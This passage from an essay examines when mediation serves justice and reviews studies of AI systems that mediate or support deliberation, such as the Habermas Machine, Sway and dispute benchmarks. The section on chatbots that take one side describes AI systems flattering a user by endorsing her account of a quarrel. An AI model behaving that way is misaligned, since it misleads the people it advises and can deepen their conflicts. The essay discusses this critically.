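The most practical reply is that a weaker party often needs protection before a court can provide it. A tenant whose landlord has cut off the heating may prefer to have it restored tonight than to win a judgment in the spring. Howard Gadlin (1991), the ombudsperson at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, reported that most people who feel they have been sexually harassed prefer to avoid formal hearings. He had worked on roughly 110 of the 130 harassment cases pursued through the university's procedure since 1982. If most of these people would say nothing without mediation, banning it would protect the harassers.

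Similarly, the law student Mary Adkins argued that many American states should re-examine their policies of banning or restricting divorce mediation after domestic violence, as Graham (2010) reports in *Law Review Article*. Adkins was then a student director of Yale's domestic violence clinic, so she took abuse seriously.

Fiss would answer that the stronger side exploits urgent need. Both points can be true of the same tenant. A mediator can respect both by separating the urgent protection from the claim. The landlord turns the heating on now, and the tenant keeps the right to complain to the housing authority about the weeks without it. If the landlord will restore the heat only in exchange for her silence, the mediator has evidence that the landlord is exploiting her need.

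Restorative practice instead brings together someone who has suffered harm and the person responsible, usually after that person has accepted the basic facts, to discuss what would repair the damage. The wrong is therefore acknowledged first, and the needs they then discuss are the ones it created. In the nurse's case, the supervisor would have to admit how he had assigned the shifts before anyone wrote down that he was short of staff.

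Cobb was also sceptical of meetings between victims and offenders. She feared that they could intimidate victims further and violate the civil rights of the accused, and she suspected that they also domesticate violence. But this was a guess, because she had not examined any transcripts. A clearer limitation is that restorative practice has little to offer when the accused denies everything. In that case, somebody else has to establish the facts first.

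Defenders can also say that people can bargain without giving up their moral claims. Hogan warned Gamble of danger while still believing that Gamble's organization helped to kill children. Similarly, the nurse could accept a fixed rota and still file a discrimination complaint, as long as the agreement states that she can. But she may not realize this if the mediator has spent two hours calling the matter a scheduling problem.

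The mediation scholars Bush and Folger examined the standard arguments that mediation serves social justice and concluded that none of them succeeds. They still thought mediation could be compatible with social justice, depending on what the mediator does. That seems about right on the evidence here. The defenders' replies work when the mediator protects people without asking for their silence and keeps the accusation visible, and a mediator, or the designer of an AI mediator, can choose to do both.

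### A threat in the shelter dispute

Suppose an opponent of the shelter goes to a backer's house and tells her the building will burn if it opens before spring. At the next meeting the mediator, trying to be even-handed, says that feelings are running high on both sides. She writes that the backer needs to feel safe and the opponent needs to feel heard.

This is false equivalence, and looking for an integrative agreement makes it worse. Suppose the mediator assigned points to each side's outcomes, as the laboratory researchers did. The backer would get 70 points if the threats stop and 30 if the shelter opens in November. The opponent would get 60 if it opens in spring and 10 for remaining free to make threats.

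| Outcome | Backer | Opponent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats continue, shelter opens in November | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Threats continue, shelter opens in spring | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Threats stop, shelter opens in November | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Threats stop, shelter opens in spring | 70 | 60 | 130 |

The last outcome has the highest total, and both people do better than if the threats continue and the shelter opens in November, so by the usual standard it is an excellent trade. But the backer's 70 points are only for getting back the safety she had before he came to her door. He gained a winter's delay, and learned that threats work, by offering to stop doing something he had no right to do, while the people who would have slept in the shelter go without it for the winter.

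The mediator's error came before the arithmetic, when she counted the threat as an issue for negotiation. She should take it out of the bargaining. The backer may want to go to the police, and she shouldn't have to sit in a room with the man who threatened her. His promise to leave her alone is worth having this week, but she should owe him nothing for it. Enoch's argument that people needn't always meet an opponent halfway is easy to accept here, even for someone who doubts it in harder cases.

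If the man admits what he did and regrets it, a restorative meeting might let him apologize to the backer and tell her what he will do to make her feel safe again. She should be free to refuse such a meeting. If he denies everything, the mediator has no power to investigate. The mediator can still record the accusation as an accusation, refer it to someone who can investigate, and arrange separate sessions, which protect the backer without declaring the man guilty.

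The threat has little bearing on whether the backer is right about the site, and the man who made it may have a good point about traffic. The other parents threatened nobody, so it would be unjust to treat them as his accomplices. If a backer has published parents' home addresses online, the mediator should name that as well. The two acts are different kinds of wrong and neither excuses the other, so "tensions on both sides" would not accurately describe either.

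### Signs that a dispute is not symmetrical

A mediator needs signs of asymmetry that she can recognize without first deciding the moral question. In the Boston talks, for example, the pro-choice women used "violence" for attacks on clinics, while the pro-life women believed that abortion was violent too. A facilitator screening the dispute for "violence" would have had to side with one group. But all six women condemned the shootings, so a question about threats or attacks on a participant would have been acceptable to everyone.

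The clearest sign is that one party fears what the other will do if she refuses to agree. The mediator has to ask about this privately, because she may not admit her fear in front of the other party. Another sign is that one side's main concession is to stop doing something it was never entitled to do. The threat over the shelter and the landlord's offer to turn the heating back on both fit this description.

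Fiss's argument gives a mediator reason to look harder when one party can't afford to wait, get advice or walk away. He also warned about people who can't speak for themselves in the negotiation, such as prisoners or members of a large, unorganized group. The nurse's colleagues and the shelter's future residents are in this position. A mediator should also look harder when several people have made the same complaint about the same person, or when one party wants a finding or a public record and the other mainly wants privacy. People can want privacy for innocent reasons, but it also protects those who have done something wrong.

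Finally, the mediator can test the summary by giving it to someone who knows nothing about the case. If one party says the other hit her, and the reader can't tell from the summary who accused whom of what, the mediator has left out too much.

None of these signs proves who is right. A poor tenant can falsely accuse a rich company. Strong feeling is not a useful sign, since both sides of a moralized dispute usually believe they are the injured party. A mediator who expects to find an oppressor in every quarrel will also treat some people unjustly, and many disputes are between people who have behaved about equally badly.

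Fiss doubted that anyone could sort cases in advance, because the problems depend less on the subject of a lawsuit than on things that are harder to see, such as the wealth of the parties and what will happen after the judgment. An AI system that sent "discrimination" cases to a lawyer and "noise" cases to mediation would have failed the woman in the second Dutch dispute. The mediator therefore has to keep looking for signs of these problems throughout the talks.

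Finding one sign needn't end the mediation. In the original shelter dispute, before anyone made a threat, nobody seemed afraid, but the people who would sleep in the building were absent, and some parents couldn't afford to move their children to another school. The mediator could invite someone to speak for the residents and give the parents time to get advice, then discuss hours and entrances in terms of interests. But advice and extra time won't remove fear, so joint bargaining should normally stop until the frightened person is safe.

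### What working mediators want from AI

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Sixteen of the 21 were interested in AI that could assist during a session without taking over. One hoped for a language model that would list the issues and the interests involved in each. Such a list would help in many disputes, but a moral accusation can be lost in it, as the nurse's was on the flip chart.

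Another mediator, whom the researchers call Ivy, wanted a "tone-meter" that would detect angry messages and rephrase them. In her example, a parent swears at the other and writes, "you know you were supposed to pick up the kids". The suggested version is "we need to talk. I thought you were picking up our child". This is calmer, but it drops the accusation that the other parent knowingly broke an obligation and allows that there may have been a misunderstanding. If the other parent forgot, the change does no harm and may prevent a fight. If he regularly leaves the children waiting in order to punish the sender, the new wording helps him hide it. A version that kept the accusation could be just as brief: "We agreed that you would pick up the kids today, and you didn't."

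All 21 mediators judged whether a case was suitable for mediation mainly by whether the parties were willing to take part. Willingness is a sensible minimum, but someone who is afraid of her husband may also say that she is willing. The mediators hold interviews beforehand, partly to screen for safety, and one of them doubted that AI could read subtle nonverbal cues well enough to help with the screening. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that in cases of violence between individuals, an AI agent's misjudgements could damage the fragile trust between the mediator and the parties. They also ask whose values the agent should put first when the mediator, the parties, the institution and the paying client want different things. Where one party pays for the system, that question resembles Fiss's worry about money.

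Community mediators were more worried about inequality. Stephens (2025), in *AI and Community Mediation*, surveyed six leaders of mediation centres in North Carolina and Maryland before and after they read and watched material about AI. The leaders had more than twenty years of experience on average. They saw uses for AI in administration, intake and training, but they were most concerned that it would reinforce inequalities of power and weaken the parties' control over their own agreement.

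One of them, Laura Jeffords, expected that the "objective information" a chatbot supplied would reflect the dominant culture and work against poor people and members of marginalized groups. Frances Henderson wondered whether people would feel as committed to options a machine had thought of. Tracee Ford was more hopeful. As a member of several marginalized groups, she was used to other people being in charge, and she thought AI might be more compassionate than humans.

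Most of the six had little experience with AI, and they saw the material in March 2024, so their doubts about its abilities may be out of date. The concern about power is less dated, because a more capable system can still give a threat and a parking problem one line each in a list.

One mediator in the 2026 interviews wanted to use text to collect more information before a case begins, since he found robots on the phone annoying. A private questionnaire might well help some people report a threat they would never mention in a joint session. But the system can't detect who else is in the room, and a controlling husband may be reading his wife's answers or typing them himself. Even if she reports that all is well, a human mediator should speak to her alone before anyone asks what she is willing to trade.

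## Experiments with AI in live disagreements

These mediators were mostly describing tools they hoped for or feared. Researchers have tested AI systems with thousands of people who disagree about gun laws, asylum, facial recognition and other public questions. None of the trials compared describing a dispute in terms of interests with keeping its moral language, so they test interest reframing only indirectly. But in several trials, the AI improved conversations without asking anyone to restate a moral claim as something they want.

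### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known of these systems is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on groups of about five British adults, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

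Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model combined these opinions into 16 candidate statements. A smaller model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election. Members then ranked several winning statements and wrote private criticisms of the group's favourite. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, which the group also ranked. The process took about 15 minutes per question, and everyone knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

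An election like this can favour practical wording even if nobody asks for it. Suppose five people in the shelter dispute rank three statements as follows.

| Who | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two backers | The town owes everyone a bed | Open it with a separate entrance | No shelter belongs beside a school |
| Two parents | No shelter belongs beside a school | Open it with a separate entrance | The town owes everyone a bed |
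| One neighbour | Open it with a separate entrance | The town owes everyone a bed | No shelter belongs beside a school |

The statement about the entrance beats each of the others by three votes to two. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, always picks a statement that wins every head-to-head contest. The group would therefore get a statement that contains neither moral claim, although only one person liked it best. If a third parent replaced the neighbour, "No shelter belongs beside a school" would win instead, however strongly the backers objected.

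Rankings record the order of people's preferences but not their strength. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), gives a good reason for using them. If the system weighed strength of feeling, people could gain influence by exaggerating. But rankings also give a sacred value no more weight than a mild preference. An earlier version of the system tried other rules, including one that considered only the most dissenting member. That rule would better protect a person with a sacred value, but it would also let one immovable participant decide the wording. The choice of rule matters a good deal because the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

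### What the groups preferred and how their views moved

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by giving one member of each of 75 groups the job, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were clearer and more informative, though not significantly fairer as summaries. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional.

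The groups also became less divided. The researchers subtracted the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge, so some part of the mediation seems to have helped. That part may be writing privately to a mediator who then proposes common wording, rather than the use of AI, because views converged similarly in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

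On average, the statements gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their positions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. Participants' own views nevertheless moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The researchers calculated the weights by converting each text into numbers and placing it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The weights therefore measure how far a statement leaned towards the minority's position, but not whether it kept the minority's reasons. For example, "Open the shelter, but with guards" leans towards the parents but leaves out their claim that adults must not gamble with children's safety.

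A representative sample of 200 people from the British population later used the machine in a virtual citizens' assembly. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change. Brexit was probably closer than most of the other topics to a dispute in which the two sides condemn each other.

Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements that participants would endorse, so the statements could restate values, describe interests or do both. They did not report whether participants thought their opponents were wicked. They also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, and participants wrote to the machine instead of to each other. The results are good evidence that AI can help strangers agree on a text about public policy, but weaker evidence that it can help people who have already called each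 other cruel and reckless.

Critics also object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

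Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a "settled disagreement", and that private mediation gives up the chance to build relationships. The criticism about relationships is harder to answer. The abortion leaders in Boston came to trust each other over years of meeting in person, and fifteen minutes of writing to an AI is unlikely to build the same trust.

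### Rewording messages about gun control

An AI can also let the two sides talk to each other and help only with the wording. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who did not. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3. At every other turn, it offered three new versions of that person's next message. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged the partner's view with words such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue", and the third was more polite. The writer could send or edit any of them, or keep the original.

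Writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Their partners, who had no assistant, rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to their opponents, and about 6 points more willing if the writer had received all four planned suggestions. The writers did not enjoy the conversation more, but their respect for opponents rose nearly as much as their partners' did. Neither person's opinion of gun laws changed more than in ordinary chats.

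The gains were modest, and Argyle and colleagues did not detect them in a follow-up nearly three months later. The 6-point figure comes from only the 44% of participants whose chats ran to full length, and it depends on the assumption that the suggestions didn't affect who left.

The assistant's designers wanted it to change the tone of a message and keep the content. It did not reframe gun control as a conflict of interests. Its task was closer to taking the anger out of a moral accusation but leaving the accusation in place. The designers sorted messages into topics such as background checks and school safety, and found that rewording left the mix of topics unchanged. But this test is too coarse to show whether accusations survived, since "You don't care if children get shot" and "I worry about safety in schools" would probably both count as school safety.

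The choice also protected only the writer, who saw both versions, while her partner saw only the one she sent. This is not so different from a parent deleting an insult before sending a message. The problem would be more serious if the software changed the message on its own, or if the deleted words included a threat.

Argyle and colleagues measured respect but not whether participants considered each other evil. The participants were strangers who had no quarrel before they met and nothing to decide together. An exploratory analysis found the largest effects in pairs that disagreed most at the start, which is encouraging for harder disputes.

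### Reflecting before a discussion

A parent about to face the backers might do better if she first spent a few minutes thinking about what she knows and what she is assuming. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed Medicaid work requirements, police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

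Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, which of their beliefs were facts and which were assumptions, and how someone on the other side might reason. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Other participants answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

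The researchers scored the discussions partly on how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31), so about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. The chatbot groups also scored higher than groups that had reflected alone (d = 0.27). The chatbot raised scores in groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38 against the video) but made no detectable difference in groups where everyone leaned the same way.

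Reflecting alone lowered people's estimates of how well they understood the policy, but also made their positions slightly more extreme than the video did. This is a reason not to give the parents a worksheet to complete alone at home. After using the chatbot, people reported a little more empathy for opponents than after reflecting alone (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17). Most differences between the conditions disappeared once people had talked to each other, but the difference in empathy remained.

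One weakness is that the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, led the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards the style of argument it had just encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and against human readings of 108 messages, and found them reliable. But these checks could have missed a small bias towards one condition, and the effect itself is fairly small.

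The chatbot did not tell participants that their values were really interests, yet some arrived at practical proposals themselves. In the Medicaid discussion, one suggested fewer hours of low-impact volunteering for people who were sick or injured. Li and colleagues did not report whether participants saw each other as evil, and people who disagree about broadcasting budgets seldom do. The result suggests that mediators could try a neutral conversation about assumptions before deciding that the moral language must be removed.

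### Chatbots that play the opponent

Some people dislike the other side too much to agree to a meeting. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* measured this reluctance by asking American partisans to choose between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a period of time. The typical participant found the talk as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was human, and 5.06 minutes if it was an AI.

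The conversations then improved how people felt about real opponents. Democrats who talked for ten minutes with a bot representing a Republican rated Republicans at 29 on a 100-point warmth scale, compared with 17 among those who had debated with a chatbot about cats and dogs. In another experiment, 67% of people who had talked with an opposing bot chose a real conversation with an opponent over thinking about death, compared with 61% of the others. But in a new group of Democrats, the gain in warmth that remained a week later (d = 0.05) was not statistically significant. A short session with a bot might therefore help get the parents to a meeting, if the meeting is held soon afterwards.

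The bots mainly corrected people's beliefs about their opponents, though they did so imperfectly. When the researchers gave the Republican bot a questionnaire about the environment, its answers were less pro-environmental than those of real Republicans (d = 0.61). Democrats still learned something from it because their own guesses were even further off. A mediator preparing the parents for a meeting would do better to use what the backers have told her than a model's portrayal of a typical backer.

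In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans each discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with the participant, and the researchers varied its party and opinion separately. They measured the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other, and compared each condition with talking to a bot that shared the participant's party and opinion.

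An opponent who agreed reduced the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by 5.3 points, mostly because people warmed to the other party. A member of their own party who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own. Both count as less polarization, but a town gains little if parents only come to like their own side less. People's opinions on the issue did not change, and at least four weeks later the conditions no longer differed in warmth.

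These bots argued for positions and did not look for the interests behind them. The warmth scores also do not show how many participants thought the other side was evil, although a rating of 17 out of 100 is cold. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that a mediator might invite early comments from a backer who shares the parents' worry about the entrance, though she would have to find a real person, while the researchers could invent one.

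### What Sway's figures show

Sway is a chat platform that pairs students who disagree about subjects including abortion, immigration and homelessness. According to Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway*, an AI called Guide asks both students for reasons and evidence, points out assumptions, and answers factual questions. The platform blocks slurs and personal attacks. If a comment is unconstructive, the platform suggests more respectful wording with the same meaning, whereas Argyle's assistant suggested new wording regardless of tone.

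More than 11,000 students have used the chat tool Sway. Heterodox Academy's *Sway* (2026) reports that 56% of students who began at one end of the opinion scale finished with a more moderate view, as did 51.5% on the most polarizing subjects. The share of students with extreme views fell by 23%. These figures compare answers before and after a chat, with no control group.

The 56% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. People rarely answer a survey the same way twice, and students who first chose 7 on a seven-point scale could only repeat that answer or choose a lower one. Some would therefore appear to moderate even if the conversation had no effect. The fall in the overall share of extreme answers is better evidence, because chance moves from 6 to 7 would roughly offset chance moves down from 7. But students may also have given milder answers because they had just completed an exercise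 in open-mindedness.

Students did like the platform. Heterodox Academy reports that 93% felt their partner respected them, and 87% of more than 3,500 students agreed that Guide treated both sides with equal respect. Results were slightly less positive at Bowdoin, an American college, where 60% of participating students rated Sway "good" or "awesome" (Bowdoin, 2026).

Guide keeps the moral subject in view and asks students to defend what they think about it, so Sway is closer to an open discussion of values than to interest reframing. Sway flagged fewer than 0.4% of more than 250,000 messages as unconstructive, so its users seldom seem to have treated each other as villains. The software may be responsible for this, but the users are also classmates doing coursework, and they pose no practical threat to each other, such as a plan to put something next to a school.

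*The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Sway's own test of success is whether students understood the reasoning of the person they disagreed with. Simon Cullen, one of the developers, says close to half of participants are surprised by the quality of the other side's arguments. Understanding is a better test than more moderate views, so it is odd that the promotional figures lead with how many students became less extreme.

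### When the chatbot takes one side

Guide hears from both students, but a person who takes a quarrel to a chatbot alone gives it only her side, and she may not tell anyone she consulted it. *Designed to Agree* mentions that some users are increasingly reluctant to admit relying on AI for personal matters. Suppose a parent describes her argument with a backer and asks whether she was unreasonable. A chatbot that tends to agree with users will tell her she wasn't. If the backer does the same, both will come to the next meeting believing that a neutral party has judged in their favour.

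None of the trials above tested flattery in a personal quarrel, but Kim and colleagues' comparison offers indirect evidence. People were less satisfied talking with a bot that defied their expectations, either by disagreeing from within their own party or by agreeing from the other, but those conversations reduced hostility more. A company that adjusts its chatbot to please users may therefore end up with one that fails to ease their quarrels or makes them worse. Li and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to ordinary commercial chatbots, because they designed theirs to be neutral.

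Interest reframing can be flattery. If the supervisor whom the nurse accused asked a chatbot for advice and was told that he "needs reliable cover at night", he would not have to consider whether he discriminated. An AI that prepares one party privately should therefore ask what the other person accuses them of, and whether any of it is right, before listing what they need.

### Is the middle the right place to end up?

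Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, object to chatbots whose designers count a move to the middle of an opinion scale as success. A radical moral disagreement, such as the one over abortion, is tied to people's identities and persists even when conditions for discussion are good. They argue that it often has no principled middle ground, because each side can reason coherently from different basic values. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration may have reconsidered, but she may also be tired or deferring to a chatbot that sounds confident, and her score would be the same in each case.

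They propose instead that AI should help people understand what they value and exactly where they disagree with an opponent. Their prototype, CONSIDER, first asks a user for her belief and her reasons, then shows her a summary to correct. A separate AI agent writes a stable profile of someone who disagrees, so that the opposing view doesn't gradually shift to please her. Another agent argues from that profile and tries to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. At the end, the user receives an analysis of where the two views agree and differ.

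The idea behind CONSIDER draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought an opposing view can be right or partly right, or can at least help people understand their own. Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and raised several worries, including that people might treat it as a debate to win or come to prefer it to talking with humans. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values.

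Their objection to the midpoint is sound. The middle of a scale also depends on how the question is worded. A backer who wants this one shelter might be near the middle on "every neighbourhood should have a shelter" and at one end on "the town should have no shelters", without changing her mind. There is no reason to think that the truth, or a fair settlement, lies at the midpoint.

But the objection applies to few of the trials described here. The interventions tested by Argyle and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues changed how people regarded each other, not their opinions. Li and colleagues explicitly declined to treat a change of opinion as good or bad. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues accept that the Habermas Machine doesn't aim at the midpoint, and the machine's measure of agreement would reach 100 if a whole group moved to one extreme. The objection applies most clearly to the moderation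 figures in Sway's publicity.

Clarifying values also doesn't settle what to do when people have to decide together. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list a collision of views, especially over collective decisions, among the marks of a radical moral disagreement. After an hour with CONSIDER, a parent and a backer might each know exactly why they disagree about what the town owes the homeless, but the council would still have to vote on the building. The parent and the backer can look for a compromise on the terms of an agreement without moderating their beliefs, so the parent can remain at 7 on "this site is wrong" and still help choose the entrance.

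Some changes of opinion are also desirable. A parent who greatly overestimates how much crime shelters bring should move towards the evidence, even though it may support a view at one end of the scale. An AI mediator could try to correct factual mistakes, let people decide their own values, and look for terms both sides can accept. Researchers could judge its success by asking each party to describe the other's view, then asking the other whether the description was right. The abortion leaders in Boston might well have passed that test, although none of them moved towards the middle.

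## Tests of how language models read and mediate disputes

An AI system that tells a parent and a backer where they disagree has to be right. If it mistakes a clash over what the town owes homeless people for a disagreement about crime figures, it will offer them statistics when they are arguing about duty, and any practical restatement it writes will leave out that argument.

### Telling facts from values

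In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) tested whether people can distinguish disagreements about consequences from disagreements about what is right. They had 95 Americans read a short conversation between two managers, Wilson and Smith, about opening a daycare centre at work. In the version about consequences, Wilson thought the centre might reduce absenteeism, and Smith thought it would expose the company to lawsuits. In the version about what is right, Wilson said that a company that calls itself a family should act like one, and Smith said it was unfair to spend company money on only some employees.

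Participants then rated statements about the source of the disagreement on a scale of 1 to 5. Some statements were abstract, such as "They disagree because they have conflicting values", and others mentioned the daycare centre. The table gives the average ratings for the abstract statements.

| What the managers disagreed about | Rated as a disagreement about consequences | Rated as a disagreement about values |
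|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 4.08 | 2.15 |
| What was right | 3.26 | 3.54 |

People easily recognized the managers' disagreement about consequences. But when the managers disagreed about what was right, people saw almost as much disagreement about consequences as about values, and the difference of 0.28 was not statistically significant. They weren't entirely wrong, because Smith's complaint about fairness depends on a claim about who would benefit.

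Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024), in *LLMs as mediators*, gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models could reliably tell factual disagreement from moral disagreement. But when the managers disagreed about what was right, both models overestimated the factual disagreement and underestimated the moral one, compared with people. GPT-4 did this most with the concrete statements about the daycare centre, which are closer to what a mediator would ask about in a real dispute.

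These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the systems a town might use today. Newer benchmarks mostly test whether a model can bring the parties to agree, which is a different ability. The 2024 test is still worth repeating, because the models' error would favour interest reframing. In a second experiment from 2023, 475 people expected managers who differed over morals to dislike and avoid each other more, and to agree less often, than managers who differed over consequences. (An earlier attempt with 463 people had found no clear difference.) A mediator who underestimates the moral disagreement may therefore expect the parties to settle more easily than they will.

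A repeat should also include a third version of the conversation, in which, for example, Wilson wants the centre simply because he has a toddler. Koçak and colleagues define "moral" broadly enough to cover any judgement about what is desirable, including profit, so their test separates beliefs about facts from everything people care about, but doesn't separate interests from values. A model could pass it and still turn a principle into a preference.

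### Two parents, two diagnoses

Suppose a parent who objects to a planned shelter writes to an AI mediator, "My sister's town opened one of these and there were break-ins all along her street." The mediator replies that she and the backers disagree about what will happen, and offers to find that town's police records for the years before and after its shelter opened. This diagnosis is correct because her objection depends on a prediction, and the records might change her mind or the backers'.

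A second parent writes, "Maybe nothing would ever happen, but the council was ready to take that chance with our children and never asked us." The mediator sends him the same records and adds that everybody wants a safe street. The mediator has misdiagnosed his complaint. The parent already accepts that there may be no crime, and is disputing who may impose a risk on whose children.

He would probably notice, because the mediator has addressed a concern he didn't raise, and he would be just as angry if the records showed no break-ins. The backers might not notice, and if they see only the restatement, they will offer a guard and a camera, and he will look unreasonable when he refuses both.

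The mediator could prevent this by asking each parent, "If the records showed no increase in crime, would you still object?" Anyone who says yes can explain what would still be wrong. The answers can mislead, since people sometimes present a practical worry as a principle. The mediator should also show each parent the restatement before the backers see it, and make it easy for the parent to say that it misses their point.

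### When to step in and what to say

Early tests of models as mediators had encouraging results. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *Robots in the Middle*, wrote 50 disputes and asked models and human annotators to choose a type of intervention and then write the message. Raters who didn't know which was which found the models' messages at least as good as the humans' in 84% of cases, but the models' choice of intervention at least as good in only 62%. The models compared better with the humans at writing messages than at choosing the type of intervention, which is closer to diagnosing the dispute.

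In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read recorded arguments over a basketball jersey. After every exchange, the model rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended in deadlock and 3.16 in those the parties settled. Of 106 onlookers who compared one of its messages with a novice mediator's, 71 preferred the model's.

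The model had to give one of four reasons for stepping in: escalation, impasse, miscommunication or unreasonable demands. It could not answer that one party had wronged the other, although that was the buyer's complaint. Hale and colleagues think successful mediation depends on turning the parties' attention from the past to a possible agreement. Trina Grillo objected to this approach in custody mediation. A designer could at least add wrongdoing as a fifth reason.

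Models did much worse on timing in *CC-Mediation*, the benchmark of cross-cultural disputes. Six models each read ten-turn dialogues and had to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. The right answer was always one of six turns, so random guessing among them would be right 16.7% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from 11.3% to 35.8%. Most tended to pick early turns whatever the dialogue contained, and prompting the models to reason step by step made five of the six less accurate.

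The two results are compatible, because it is easier to see that a conversation is going badly than to identify the exact turn where it went wrong. The models in *CC-Mediation* were also old or small, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training on 1,503 similar dialogues raised the accuracy of three small models to between 92% and 98%, so the problem seems fixable, at least for dialogues produced the same way as the training examples.

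### Claiming that everyone shares the same values

A mediator can also misread a dispute by assuming that the parties fundamentally agree. *CC-Mediation* measures progress on a scale by Milton Bennett, whose six stages run from not noticing cultural differences to being comfortable in several cultures. People at the third stage, called Minimization, explain differences away by assuming that everybody is basically alike. The benchmark treats Minimization as a stage that a mediator should help people move past.

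Yet its main illustration of a successful intervention comes close to minimizing. Ryan, from Cyprus, and Mia, from Singapore, disagree about what makes a good neighbour. The mediator responds with a "Shared-values Reframe" about a positive living environment. Ryan and Mia may well both want one, as almost everyone does, but that doesn't settle what either may expect of a neighbour. Saying "We all care about children" in the shelter dispute would have the same weakness.

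The benchmark's main score is the number of stages a speaker advances, averaged over the rest of the conversation. Without guidance, the six models scored between 0.68 and 1.44. When given a description of the stages and how to respond to them, they scored between 0.74 and 1.54, compared with 1.64 for the benchmark's own sample interventions. These scores don't measure how often a model claimed that values were shared. The benchmark's designers also acknowledge that a speaker can sound more accepting just to avoid embarrassment.

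The scale also has a moral assumption built in, because success begins at the fourth stage, Acceptance, where a person recognizes a cultural difference as an equally valid alternative. This is a good aim when neighbours disagree about how often to visit, but if one side is defending something cruel, moving people toward Acceptance would be false equivalence, and the benchmark would reward it. Its designers warn against using the scale to suppress legitimate disagreement.

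One experiment suggests that a model can diagnose a dispute correctly and still write the wrong message. Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect a speaker's stage from the internal activity of three small models. Without guidance, the classifiers were right about 95% of the time just before the model began to write, but about 83% of the time in its final layer once it had finished. So even if a model can name the moral disagreement when asked, designers should still check whether its messages to the parties reflect this.

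### Mediating between simulated parties

Real mediations are usually private, so researchers often have language models play the parties. For *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built 40 disputes from real cases in eight fields, including healthcare, business and public policy. They kept only disputes in which the simulated parties had failed three times to agree without help. Eight models then mediated each dispute under 15 conditions, which varied features such as the parties' tempers, cultures and bargaining styles.

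The main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that a mediator removes. Suppose the parties reach 0.40 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement) without a mediator, and 0.60 with one. The mediator has closed 0.20 of the 0.60 gap between 0.40 and full agreement, or a third. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the gap on average, and the weakest closed 15.7%. Stronger models have since appeared, so 34.4% is not an upper limit.

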